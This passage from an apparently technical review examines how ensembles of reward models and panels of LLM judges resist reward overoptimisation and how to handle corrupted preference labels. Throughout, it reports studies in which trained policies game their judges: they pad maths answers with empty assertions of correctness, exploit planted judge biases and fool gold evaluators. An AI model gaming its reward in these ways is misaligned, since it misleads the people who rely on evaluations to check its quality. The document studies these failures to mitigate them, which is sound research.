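Researchers first tested combined rewards under optimisation with reward models instead of prompted judges. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, copied the gold-model design with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They trained five reward models with 44 million parameters on the same labels, changing only the random seed. In one version of the data they flipped 25% of the labels. They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum ("worst-case optimisation") and an uncertainty-penalised mean,

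mean − λ · variance of the five scores

With best-of-n, the plain mean, the minimum and the penalised mean all beat the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and roughly 75% with noisy ones. None of the three overoptimised with clean labels, even at n = 12,500, and only the plain mean did with noisy labels.

Reinforcement learning with PPO was a harder test. Using the minimum or the penalised mean reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy then improved considerably less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) later reproduced the fall in gold reward under PPO with a single model and reduced it with an ensemble that needs fewer computing resources, one model with three output heads.

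Under noisy labels, the variance in the five models' scores for the policy's answers grew about 2.5-fold when PPO trained on the mean, but only about 20% with the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy evidently exploited the mean by drifting toward answers that some of the models overrated and others did not.

In the example with the generous judge, the penalised mean would have ranked the sound answer above the false one. The false answer's ten scores have a variance of 0.150 and the sound answer's 0.0245, so with λ = 0.5 their rewards are 3.025 and 3.038. But variance can come from a conflict between rubrics as well as from a faulty judge. An excellent long answer that loses marks only for conciseness is penalised in the same way. The five reward models in the experiment all estimated the same quantity, so their disagreement was a clearer sign of error than disagreement on a panel with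 ten rubrics would be.

The experiment also covers only one kind of bad label, random flips, which tend to leave the order of answers intact on average (section 5). All five models were trained on the same flipped labels, so the ensemble could remove chance differences in how each model fitted the noise. If the labels had favoured long answers, all five would have learned to favour them.

The main finding of *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) is that the reward models in an ensemble can share errors. The paper used ensembles both to train policies and to choose among finished answers. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and the advantage was larger when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the fine-tuning seed. Even the more varied ensembles allowed some forms of reward hacking, because every member made the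 same mistake. This suggests that a panel of judges built on different underlying models offers more protection than repeated runs of one model, although section 4 showed that models from different companies can also have highly correlated errors.

WARM, proposed by Ramé and colleagues in 2024, averages the parameters of several reward models, whereas an ensemble averages their scores. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), this makes the reward more reliable on answers unlike the training data. Averaging parameters should also weaken the effect of a corrupted label that only one model has memorised, but it should preserve a bias that all the models have learned from the labels. WARM has little use in a panel, because prompted judges from different companies have no matching parameters to average. Developers could average the parameters of several fitted aggregators, but if the aggregators are weighted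 sums, this gives exactly the same reward as averaging their outputs.

### Policies trained against LLM judges

Rentschler and Roberts (2026) came closest to testing a panel directly in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school maths problems without showing it or its judges the solutions. After each attempt, a judge read the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost as fast as with a reward that checked the real answers.

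In longer runs with the policy as its own judge, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with empty assertions that the answer had to be correct, or repeated the final answer many times. The researchers then used the policy, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo-Base as a panel of four judges. The average reward was smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the judges rewarded.

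The aggregator was stricter than a plain mean, which makes the result more troubling. Because it averaged logarithms, one very low probability sharply reduced the reward. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the plain mean is 0.745, while the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 0.31. An answer needed high probabilities from nearly every judge to earn a high reward, and the policy learned to produce such answers.

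The panel was weak, though. All four judges were small, one of them was the policy, and accuracy had already fallen when SmolLM3 was the only judge. The judges also answered the same question, so the experiment provides little evidence about ten separate rubrics. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the judge the correct answer for 1% of the prompts, the collapse largely disappeared, which suggests that missing information was a bigger problem than having too few judges.

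Afrin and Shihab offer a theory of what a panel can and can't prevent. They split the judges' errors into a part that all judges share and a part that differs between them. Averaging shrinks the second part and leaves the first alone. If v is the variance of the mean's error and the errors have roughly normal tails, picking the best of K answers overstates its quality by at most

√(2v · log K)

on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. Let each judge's error have a standard deviation of σ. For 64 answers, the limit is 2.9σ with one judge and 0.9σ with ten independent judges. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, close to what Kohli measured, it is 2.0σ with ten judges and 1.8σ with any number of them, for the same reason that the effective number of judges levels off.

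They also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal the shared part. An error that every judge makes causes no disagreement, so an uncertainty penalty can't target it.

In their experiment, a small model wrote 32 solutions to each maths problem, and five learned evaluators from three model families scored them to choose one. On 120 test problems, choosing by the mean score gave a correct solution 10.0% of the time, although at least one of the 32 was correct for about 37% of the problems. The minimum and the uncertainty-penalised mean reached 10.8%, CARE (the method from section 4 that looks for hidden factors) 9.2% and the best single evaluator 7.5%. None of the differences from the mean was statistically clear. Across all possible panels, five evaluators chose correctly 2.8 percentage points more often than one (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The model solved only about 3% of the problems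 per attempt, so the test had little power to distinguish the ways of combining scores. It also involved no training.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide the best close look at what training does to a judge's errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts with checklists, using a single judge for training and a panel of three (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) to check its decisions. Every 25 steps, they counted the checklist items that the training judge had newly begun to credit but all three panel judges rejected.

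| Training judge | Subject | Wrongly credited on a fixed test, share of all items | Rejected by all referees, share of newly credited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 10.3% | 39% rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 63% rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medical | 4.8% | 15–21%, no trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no trend |

The last two columns have different bases, so the gap between them overstates the effect of training. The rise within the last column doesn't have this problem. When the policy was trained with the weaker judge, a growing share of what it learned was how to earn undeserved credit. On HealthBench, that policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

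The two judges made the same kinds of errors in similar proportions. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the other judge, but for both, roughly a third came from items that the answer only partly met, a third from content it only implied, and slightly less than a third from loose matches on the topic. Putting both judges on one panel would probably leave many of these errors in place, because an answer that partly meets an item can mislead both.

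Even training against the stronger judge didn't guarantee better answers. In *Checking the Checkers*, referees who used the checklists preferred the trained policy, but referees without them preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less accurate and less relevant. A panel with general rubrics might do better here, because its judges for truthfulness and conciseness would give these answers lower scores. The aggregator could still learn to ignore those scores from its training labels, for example if the labels favour long answers.

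The LLM judge used to evaluate a trained policy can also be fooled. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with ordinary judges showed severe reward hacking. Policies trained with judges that reason before scoring kept improving according to the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, and the improvement suddenly sped up after 700 to 1,000 steps. *Checking the Checkers* interprets this as hacking that had spread to the gold judge. One policy trained with a reasoning judge won 89.6% of creative writing comparisons on Arena-Hard-V2, again by fooling the judge. A study that uses one LLM to check a policy trained with another may therefore miss overoptimisation if the two LLMs share a weakness.

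A policy trained against faulty judges does not always exploit every fault. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed for planting known biases in a judge. *Checking the Checkers* summarises experiments of this kind in which policies began exploiting six of eight planted biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Policies took longer to find biases that were less entangled with the task. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) is about predicting such reward hacking before training starts. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) is about judges that can be fooled by almost empty answers.

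A fitted reward can amplify or suppress such a fault. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) fits a reward to a judge's verdicts on checklist items, without preference labels, and tests how closely the resulting GRPO advantages match those from clean verdicts. At a corruption level of 20%, the fitted reward beat the comparison score in all 19 tests when random errors affected 30% of the items. It lost in all 19 when the judge became more lenient toward longer answers. Fitting can discount a few bad items, but leniency toward longer answers affects many items together, and the method apparently treats their agreement as evidence of quality.

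### Rewards that shrink and rewards that change order

Section 5 argued that compressed labels do less harm to a policy than their effect on R² suggests. The formula for the best policy makes this exact. Suppose corrupted labels turn every reward r into 2 + 0.6r. Then

e^((2 + 0.6r)/β) = e^(2/β) · e^(r/(1.67β))

The first factor is the same for every answer, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The result is the policy for the original reward with a penalty 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as large. If one answer scores 0.5 points higher than another and β = 0.25, training with the correct reward multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer by 7.4, and training with the compressed reward multiplies them by 3.3. The policy learns the right preference but less strongly, and the developer can correct this by lowering β to 60% of its value.

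The same conversion works for other distortions that shrink all gaps equally. Compressing half the labels shrinks the gaps to 80% of their original size, which is equivalent to a penalty 1.25 times as heavy. Flipping a random 30% of ratings shrinks the gaps to 40%, which is equivalent to a penalty 2.5 times as heavy.

GRPO cancels the compression before it reaches the policy, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. In the standard form, which *Better Call Reward* (2026) sets out, the KL penalty is a separate term, so its balance with the advantages doesn't change either. Rentschler and Roberts left out the division because it distorts the weight of easy and hard questions. In their version, compression would shrink every advantage to 60% of its original size.

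Dividing the summed reward by the group's standard deviation doesn't help if only one judge's scale has shrunk, because that judge still has less influence on the sum. *JudgePanel* normalises each reward within the group before adding them up, which would restore the balance, but a judge's trivial differences can then count as much as its large ones.

Random errors in the reward can also act like compression. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies a reward that, with probability p, reverses all the verdicts on a group of answers together. The expected advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one, so it has the correct sign as long as p is below one half. The paper stresses that this result depends on how it corrupts rewards and doesn't hold for faulty verifiers in general.

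In fitted reward models, reward gaps don't shrink exactly in proportion to 1 − 2e, where e is the share of wrong labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped labels at random in a dataset of dialogues and measured the average reward gap between the preferred answer and the other one. Under that formula, the gap would halve when 25% of labels were wrong. It halved at 16.3% for one model and 32.6% for another. With 10% of labels swapped, the first model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points, too little for most developers to notice.

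In the same experiment, the correlation between reward and answer length grew from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the labels swapped. The swaps were unrelated to length, but as the real signal weakened, the model seems to have relied more on length, an easy cue. Lowering β or normalising the rewards would then strengthen the preference for length along with the model's other preferences.

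Rescaling the rewards can't correct an error that changes the order of the answers. In section 5, labels that favoured long answers led to rewards of 7.0 for a short answer and 7.5 for a worse, long one, where the correct rewards were 7.0 and 6.5. With β = 0.25, the corrupted rewards multiply the odds of the long answer by 7.4, when the correct rewards would divide them by 7.4. A heavier penalty slows the policy's move towards the worse answer but doesn't reverse it, and neither does normalising the rewards.

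## What protects a panel's reward from corrupted labels?

Every remedy for corrupted labels needs information beyond the labels themselves, such as more raters, a known error rate or a few labels the developer trusts. Which remedy helps depends on whether the contamination is random, shared or targeted. Random contamination is unrelated to the content of the answers. Shared contamination is a bias that most raters have, such as a preference for long answers. Targeted contamination affects one subject or one type of answer, as in the drug-interaction example in section 6.

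### Repeated labels

Suppose five raters compare the same two answers, and each picks the worse one 20% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when at least three of them err:

10 · 0.2³ · 0.8² + 5 · 0.2⁴ · 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

Five raters therefore cut the error rate from 20% to 5.8%. Three would cut it to 10.4%, and seven to 3.3%.

A shared bias removes most of this benefit. Suppose 15% of comparisons mislead every rater, perhaps because the worse answer is longer, and the raters' other errors are independent. Each rater still errs 20% of the time, but the majority of five now errs 15.2% of the time, and adding raters cannot bring that below 15%.

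Even against random errors, labeling the same comparison several times may be a poor use of a labeling budget, because fitting already averages over many answers. By the rule of thumb in section 6, 1,600 comparisons with one label each and a 20% error rate are worth about 576 clean ones. If the same 1,600 labels are spread over 320 comparisons, five to each, the majority votes are worth about 250 clean comparisons. Repeated labels make more sense when labels cost little compared with the ten judge calls that each new answer needs, and for the test set, where contamination can hide the damage done by fitting.

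A majority vote discards the minority's preference, whereas an average of ratings still counts it proportionally. Sprejer and colleagues averaged ratings from fourteen personas in one experiment, but they used only uncontaminated labels.

### Annotator models

A vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. The Dawid–Skene model from section 4, which dates from 1979, instead weights raters by their estimated reliability. For each rater, it keeps a table of how often the rater gives each label when a particular label is correct. It starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out for LLM raters:

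1. Use the raters' tables to compute, for each item, the probability that each label is the correct one.
2. Use those probabilities to update the raters' tables and the estimate of how common each correct label is.

The procedure stops when the numbers settle. Suppose it has estimated that three raters are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time. The first prefers answer A, the other two prefer answer B, and both answers were equally likely to be better beforehand. The odds in favour of A are then

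(0.9/0.1) / [(0.7/0.3) · (0.6/0.4)] = 9/3.5 ≈ 2.6

The model overrules the majority and gives A a probability of 72%.

Multiplying the odds relies on the independence assumption from section 4. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) also states this assumption in its version for LLM judges. If three of five raters favour long answers, they agree with one another, so the second step rates them as accurate and the two unbiased raters as erratic. The next round gives the biased raters more weight.

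The Dawid–Skene model has had mixed results with LLM judges. In *SkillAggregation*, Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues (2025) found that it beat a majority vote on all three tasks, with panels of eight to ten small models. Kohli found that it lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%, and attributes the drop to correlation between the judges' errors. Both tests used the model to combine judges' verdicts, not to repair the preference labels used to fit an aggregator.

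Trusted labels can give a Dawid–Skene model better starting values. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human annotations to initialise such a model of two LLM classifiers. Trusted labels are essential when there are only two raters. For a yes-or-no question, two raters' labels give three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknowns, namely two error rates for each rater and the share of items whose correct label is yes. With three raters, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns.

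A simpler annotator model would suit the offsets that Sprejer and colleagues simulated. They replaced some personas with biased versions, so each offset belonged to a particular rater, and the aggregator could have a constant for each one:

label = f(s₁, …, s_K) + constant for this rater

With 1,600 labels from fourteen personas, each persona supplies about 114. If the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, that is enough to estimate each persona's constant to within about 0.12. This model can't distinguish a corrupted rater from an honestly generous one, but that doesn't matter because constants in the reward don't affect GRPO. The model would help most when raters label different kinds of answers. If a generous rater labeled most of the long answers, the rater's high scores would look like a preference for length in an ordinary fit.

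### Losses that correct for a known flip rate

If the developer knows how often labels flip, the fitting procedure can allow for it. Let L(A) be the loss when the label says that answer A is better, and L(B) the loss when it says that B is. Suppose a share e of labels flips at random. The developer needs replacement losses L* that equal the correct losses on average:

(1 − e) · L*(A) + e · L*(B) = L(A)

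e · L*(A) + (1 − e) · L*(B) = L(B)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − e and the second by e, then subtracting, gives

L*(A) = [(1 − e) · L(A) − e · L(B)] / (1 − 2e)

At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss is 1.33 · L(A) − 0.33 · L(B). The second term cancels the average effect of the flipped labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced this correction for DPO and extended it to reward models.

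The correction removes the bias but can't restore the lost information. The paper's bound on the policy's error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e), which implies the same need for extra labels as in section 6. When e is 50%, the denominator is zero and the correction fails.

The developer also has to get the rate right. Suppose 80% of raters prefer an answer with a warning, and 20% of the labels then flip, so that the labels show a preference of 68%. The learned preference depends on the rate that the developer assumes:

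| Assumed flip rate | Learned preference for the warning | Lead in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 68% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 72.5% | 0.97 |
| 20% (correct) | 80% | 1.39 |
| 30% | 95% | 2.94 |
| 35% | 110% | No finite value |

The preference comes out too weak if the rate is set too low and exaggerated if it is set too high. Above 32%, the implied preference exceeds 100%, so training can always lower the loss by widening the lead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests rates of 5% to 20% cover most human annotation, but many of the published rates in section 6 are higher.

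Correcting a panel's reward with a single flip rate may achieve very little. Section 5 showed that flipping a random share e of ratings turns the learned reward into (1 − 2e) · m(s) + 10e. The correction subtracts 10e and divides by 1 − 2e, but GRPO would have cancelled the shift and the scaling anyway. A correction changes the order of answers only if it uses different rates for different answers.

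*CleanRM* estimates such rates. For each answer, a small network predicts the chance that a good label turned bad and the chance that a bad one turned good. The method uses these rates to undo the flips on average, and adjusts the network until the recovered labels match a set of clean labels on similar answers. It needs the clean set because noisy labels alone generally can't identify the rates, the same problem that section 5 described. In the experiments, 5% of the training data stayed clean, and simulated flips corrupted the rest at rates that varied between answers. These are the R² values on clean test labels:

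| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Correction with one rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best method without clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Best earlier method with clean labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

The third and fourth rows are almost equal, so clean labels don't help much unless the method uses them well. The corrected reward model also produced a safer policy. Qwen3-8B, trained with GRPO on the PKU-SafeRLHF rewards, had a HarmBench safety score of 0.794 with the corrected reward model, compared with 0.665 with the ordinary one.

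"Clean" here means the dataset's original labels. For UltraFeedback those are GPT-4's scores, so the correction would restore any bias in them. A small clean set can also miss a targeted fault. In the drug-interaction example, a 5% sample of the 1,000 comparisons would include only two or three about drug interactions.

### Deleting suspect labels

Data cleaning needs a second opinion on each label instead of an error rate. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways to clean four preference datasets. They added no artificial noise, trained Llama3-8B with DPO on each cleaned version, and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The scores for some of the methods were:

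| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove labels that GPT-4o disputes | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Remove labels that most of six reward models dispute | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip those labels instead | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove only labels that all six dispute | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
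| Keep the most complex prompts, whatever their labels | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing labels generally worked better than flipping them, and the committee's majority did better than GPT-4o alone. Yeh and Li looked at 50 of the HelpSteer2 examples the committee flagged and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question. Flipping the label can't fix a bad prompt, and some of the flagged labels were correct.

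This makes it doubtful that the gains came mainly from removing wrong labels. The method in the last row ignores the labels, yet GPT-4o judged its models at least as good as models trained on uncleaned data in 68% of comparisons on average, compared with 72% for the committee's models. Both figures count ties as successes, so even a model that was no better could exceed 50%. In the fifth row, removing the labels that all six models disputed halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF, while removing a larger set that included them raised it. Unstable training seems a likelier explanation than label quality. The scores also come from a reward model, whose preferences may overlap with the committee's.

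The best share of labels to remove depends on the data. Yeh and Li put it at 20% to 30%, but on UltraFeedback, removing the labels with the smallest reward gaps lowered the score at every share they tried, from 10% to 40%. Cleaning with the committee also improved DPO that used the corrected loss on all four datasets, so developers can combine the two remedies.

In a 2026 comparison using artificially flipped labels, Pan and colleagues found that filtering beat a standard loss correction. Their filter compares each label with the model's predictions for similar answers and removes a chosen share of the labels, starting with the worst matches. It reached an R² of 0.308 on HelpSteer, against 0.116 for the correction, and also did better on the other two datasets. The filter works best when the share it removes roughly equals the noise rate, so the developer still needs to estimate that rate.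 Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may fail when the noise resembles a systematic pattern in clean labels. A shared preference for long answers produces this kind of noise, because the biased labels are consistent with one another.

Deletion is not the only choice, since *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights the examples used to train reward models.

### Labels that the panel disputes

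A developer with a panel could use it as the committee and flag labels that differ sharply from the judges' scores. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that a reward model disagreed with a substantial share of labels in most task categories of public preference datasets. It recommends filtering by reward. But a disagreement can also mean that the rater has an unusual preference.

For example, suppose that out of 1,000 labels, 100 are wrong, 100 are honest minority preferences and 800 are ordinary. If the panel disputes 70% of the wrong labels, 70% of the minority preferences and 5% of the ordinary labels, it disputes 180 in total, of which only 70 are wrong. Deleting all 180 would reduce both the wrong labels and the minority preferences from 10% of the data to 3.7%. Among the fourteen personas, the child would probably lose the most labels, because the judges' scores predict its ratings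 worst.

Flags are more useful for choosing which labels a person should check. Their distribution can also reveal a targeted fault. Suppose the panel flags 10% of correct labels in the drug-interaction dataset and 90% of flipped ones. It would flag about 95 of the 950 labels on other subjects (10%), but 37 of the 50 on drug interactions (74%). A gap that large is worth investigating, even though no single flag proves that a label is corrupted. The developer would still need to ask the raters, because they would produce the same pattern if they sincerely preferred answers without warnings.

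The method can't detect a bias that the panel shares with the raters. If both favour long answers, the panel will approve the biased labels and flag the accurate ones.

### A small sample of trusted human ratings

Trusted human ratings can correct a shared bias, even if they cover only a small part of the data. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine them with the ratings of simulated people. A model first learns to predict human ratings from the persona's rating and the characteristics of the rater and the answer. The estimate of the average human rating is then

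average prediction over all answers + weighted average of (human rating − prediction) over the human sample

The weights compensate for a sample that doesn't represent the full set. In an invented example, the average prediction is 7.0. Human ratings are 0.5 points below the predictions for short answers and 2.0 points below for long ones. Long answers make up half of the full set but only 20% of the human sample, perhaps because raters skip them. Without weights, the correction would be 0.8 · (−0.5) + 0.2 · (−2.0) = −0.8, and the estimate would be 6.2. Weighting each type by its share of the full set, one half, gives a correction of −1.25 and an estimate of 5.75.

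The method is called doubly robust because its answer is valid if either the predictions or the weights are right. If the predictions are right, the differences average zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the weighted differences cancel the errors in the predictions. In practice both are somewhat wrong, and the proof requires the product of their errors to shrink fast enough as the data grow. It also requires that the same kind of rater would rate the same kind of answer alike in the sample and in the full set.

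In tests based on PRISM and DICES, two collections of rated conversations, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true average 93% and 86% of the time. Intervals from the best earlier method did so 66% and 40% of the time, and those from simply averaging the persona ratings never did. These tests were partly artificial, because GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings for PRISM and the researchers made most of the persona ratings by adding controlled errors to the human ones. For DICES they also tried real LLM personas, whose ratings correlated with the human ratings at only 0.23 for GPT-4o mini and up to 0.43 for GPT-5. With these personas, the method still gave better coverage than the best earlier method.

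A single average can't correct a reward, because the reward's overall level doesn't affect GRPO training. Guerdan and colleagues' method can also estimate averages for separate groups of answers, so a developer could use it to check whether simulated raters overrate long answers compared with short ones. A developer could also fit a small correction to the differences between human ratings and the aggregator's predictions. The paper doesn't test either of these extensions.

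The claim that about 10% human data is enough doesn't come from the main results of Sprejer and colleagues' paper. They cite Ashok and May (2025) for a looser statement, that small amounts of human supervision can guide large volumes of synthetic data without a major loss. A percentage is also the wrong unit, because the number of labels it represents depends on the size of the dataset. In *CleanRM*, the gains levelled off at about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the training data. For HelpSteer's roughly 28,000 examples, 3% is more than 800 labels, but for a panel with 1,600 labels it would be 48.

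The protection depends on the number of trusted labels for the type of answer in question. If 10% of 1,600 labels are trusted and a quarter of the answers are long, 40 of the 160 trusted labels concern long answers. With remaining errors of 1.3 points, the standard error of the difference between long and short answers is about 0.24, so a one-point bias toward length would be easy to detect. The correction has to be simple, because random error would lower R² by about 0.03 with a separate weight for each of ten judges and by about 0.13 with a 50-parameter GAM. For dangerous answers, 160 random labels are far too few, since if one answer in a thousand is dangerous, there is an 85% chance that the sample contains none. The developer should instead label extra answers with low harmlessness scores and weight the sample to restore the right proportions.

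### Aggregation without labels

A plain mean of the judges' scores uses no labels, so corrupted labels can't affect it. The loss from not fitting seems modest, because more than half of the gain from fitting in section 2 came from a change of level and scale, which has no effect on GRPO.

The mean inherits the judges' shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, so the ten are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. They also found that the best voting method depends on whether most judges or only a minority share an error, and they advise using trusted examples to choose it. Other methods designed to work without labels also tend to need a few. CARE may need human-rated answers to tell quality from bias, and Sun and colleagues tuned their label-free method on 250 labeled examples.

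### A minimum score for the safety judge

The last remedy is a rule, set in advance by the developer, that gives the lowest possible reward to any answer whose harmlessness score falls below a threshold, whatever the aggregator predicts. The rule still applies even if corrupted labels lead the aggregator to give harmlessness a negative weight.

However, the rule has no effect above the threshold. With a threshold of 2 and a negative weight on harmlessness, the policy would still gain by lowering its harmlessness score from 3.8 to 2.0. A developer can prevent this by also requiring that the reward never fall as the harmlessness score rises. Corrupted labels could then make the aggregator ignore differences in harmlessness above the threshold, but could not make it reward lower harmlessness.

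Choosing the threshold means deciding how many good answers to reject. Suppose one answer in a thousand is dangerous, and the judge rejects 95% of dangerous answers and 2% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it would reject 95 dangerous ones and 1,998 safe ones. A policy trained on these rewards might learn to avoid harmless subjects on which the judge often rejects answers. A lower threshold would let through more safe answers, but also more dangerous ones.

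Under this rule, the judge's faults directly affect the reward. A false zero from unreadable output would give a good answer the lowest reward, whereas it lowers a ten-judge mean by at most 0.4 points. If the judge is too lenient, dangerous answers get through, and the policy needs to fool only that one judge.

A very low reward for one answer also shrinks the differences between the advantages of the other answers in a GRPO group. If three answers get 7.0, 6.5 and 6.0 and a rejected one gets 0, the advantages of the best two differ by only 0.18. If the rejected answer gets 5.0 instead, one point below the lowest of the others, they differ by 0.68, and the rejected answer still ranks last. Xu and colleagues used Meta's mixture of judges (section 1) to train policies with vetoes on unsafe content and other faults, but they did not study corrupted labels.

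The table compares the remedies across the three kinds of contamination. Most of the entries for shared and targeted contamination are inferences from the arguments above. The last column lists the closest test on a panel of LLM judges.

| Remedy | Random | Shared | Targeted | Test on an LLM panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated labels | Helps | No help | Helps if few raters have the fault | Averaged persona labels, without contamination |
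| Annotator model | Helps | May make it worse | Helps if few raters have the fault | On judges' verdicts only, with mixed results |
| Corrected loss, one rate | Restores the gaps, not the lost information | No help | No help | None found |
| Corrected loss, separate rates | Helps | Helps if the clean labels are free of the bias | Helps if the clean labels cover the target | None found |
| Deleting suspect labels | Helps | Fails if the filter has the same bias | Uncertain | None found for a fitted panel |
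| Checking labels that the panel disputes | Helps | Fails if the judges have the same bias | Can reveal a pattern | None found |
| Trusted human sample | Helps | Helps | Helps if the sample covers the target | None found; tested on average ratings |
| Aggregation without labels | Unaffected | Unaffected, but keeps the judges' biases | Unaffected, but keeps the judges' biases | Yes, including the plain mean |
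| Minimum safety score | No help | Limits harm above the judge's threshold for danger | Helps only against dangerous answers | Vetoes in policy training, without corrupted labels |
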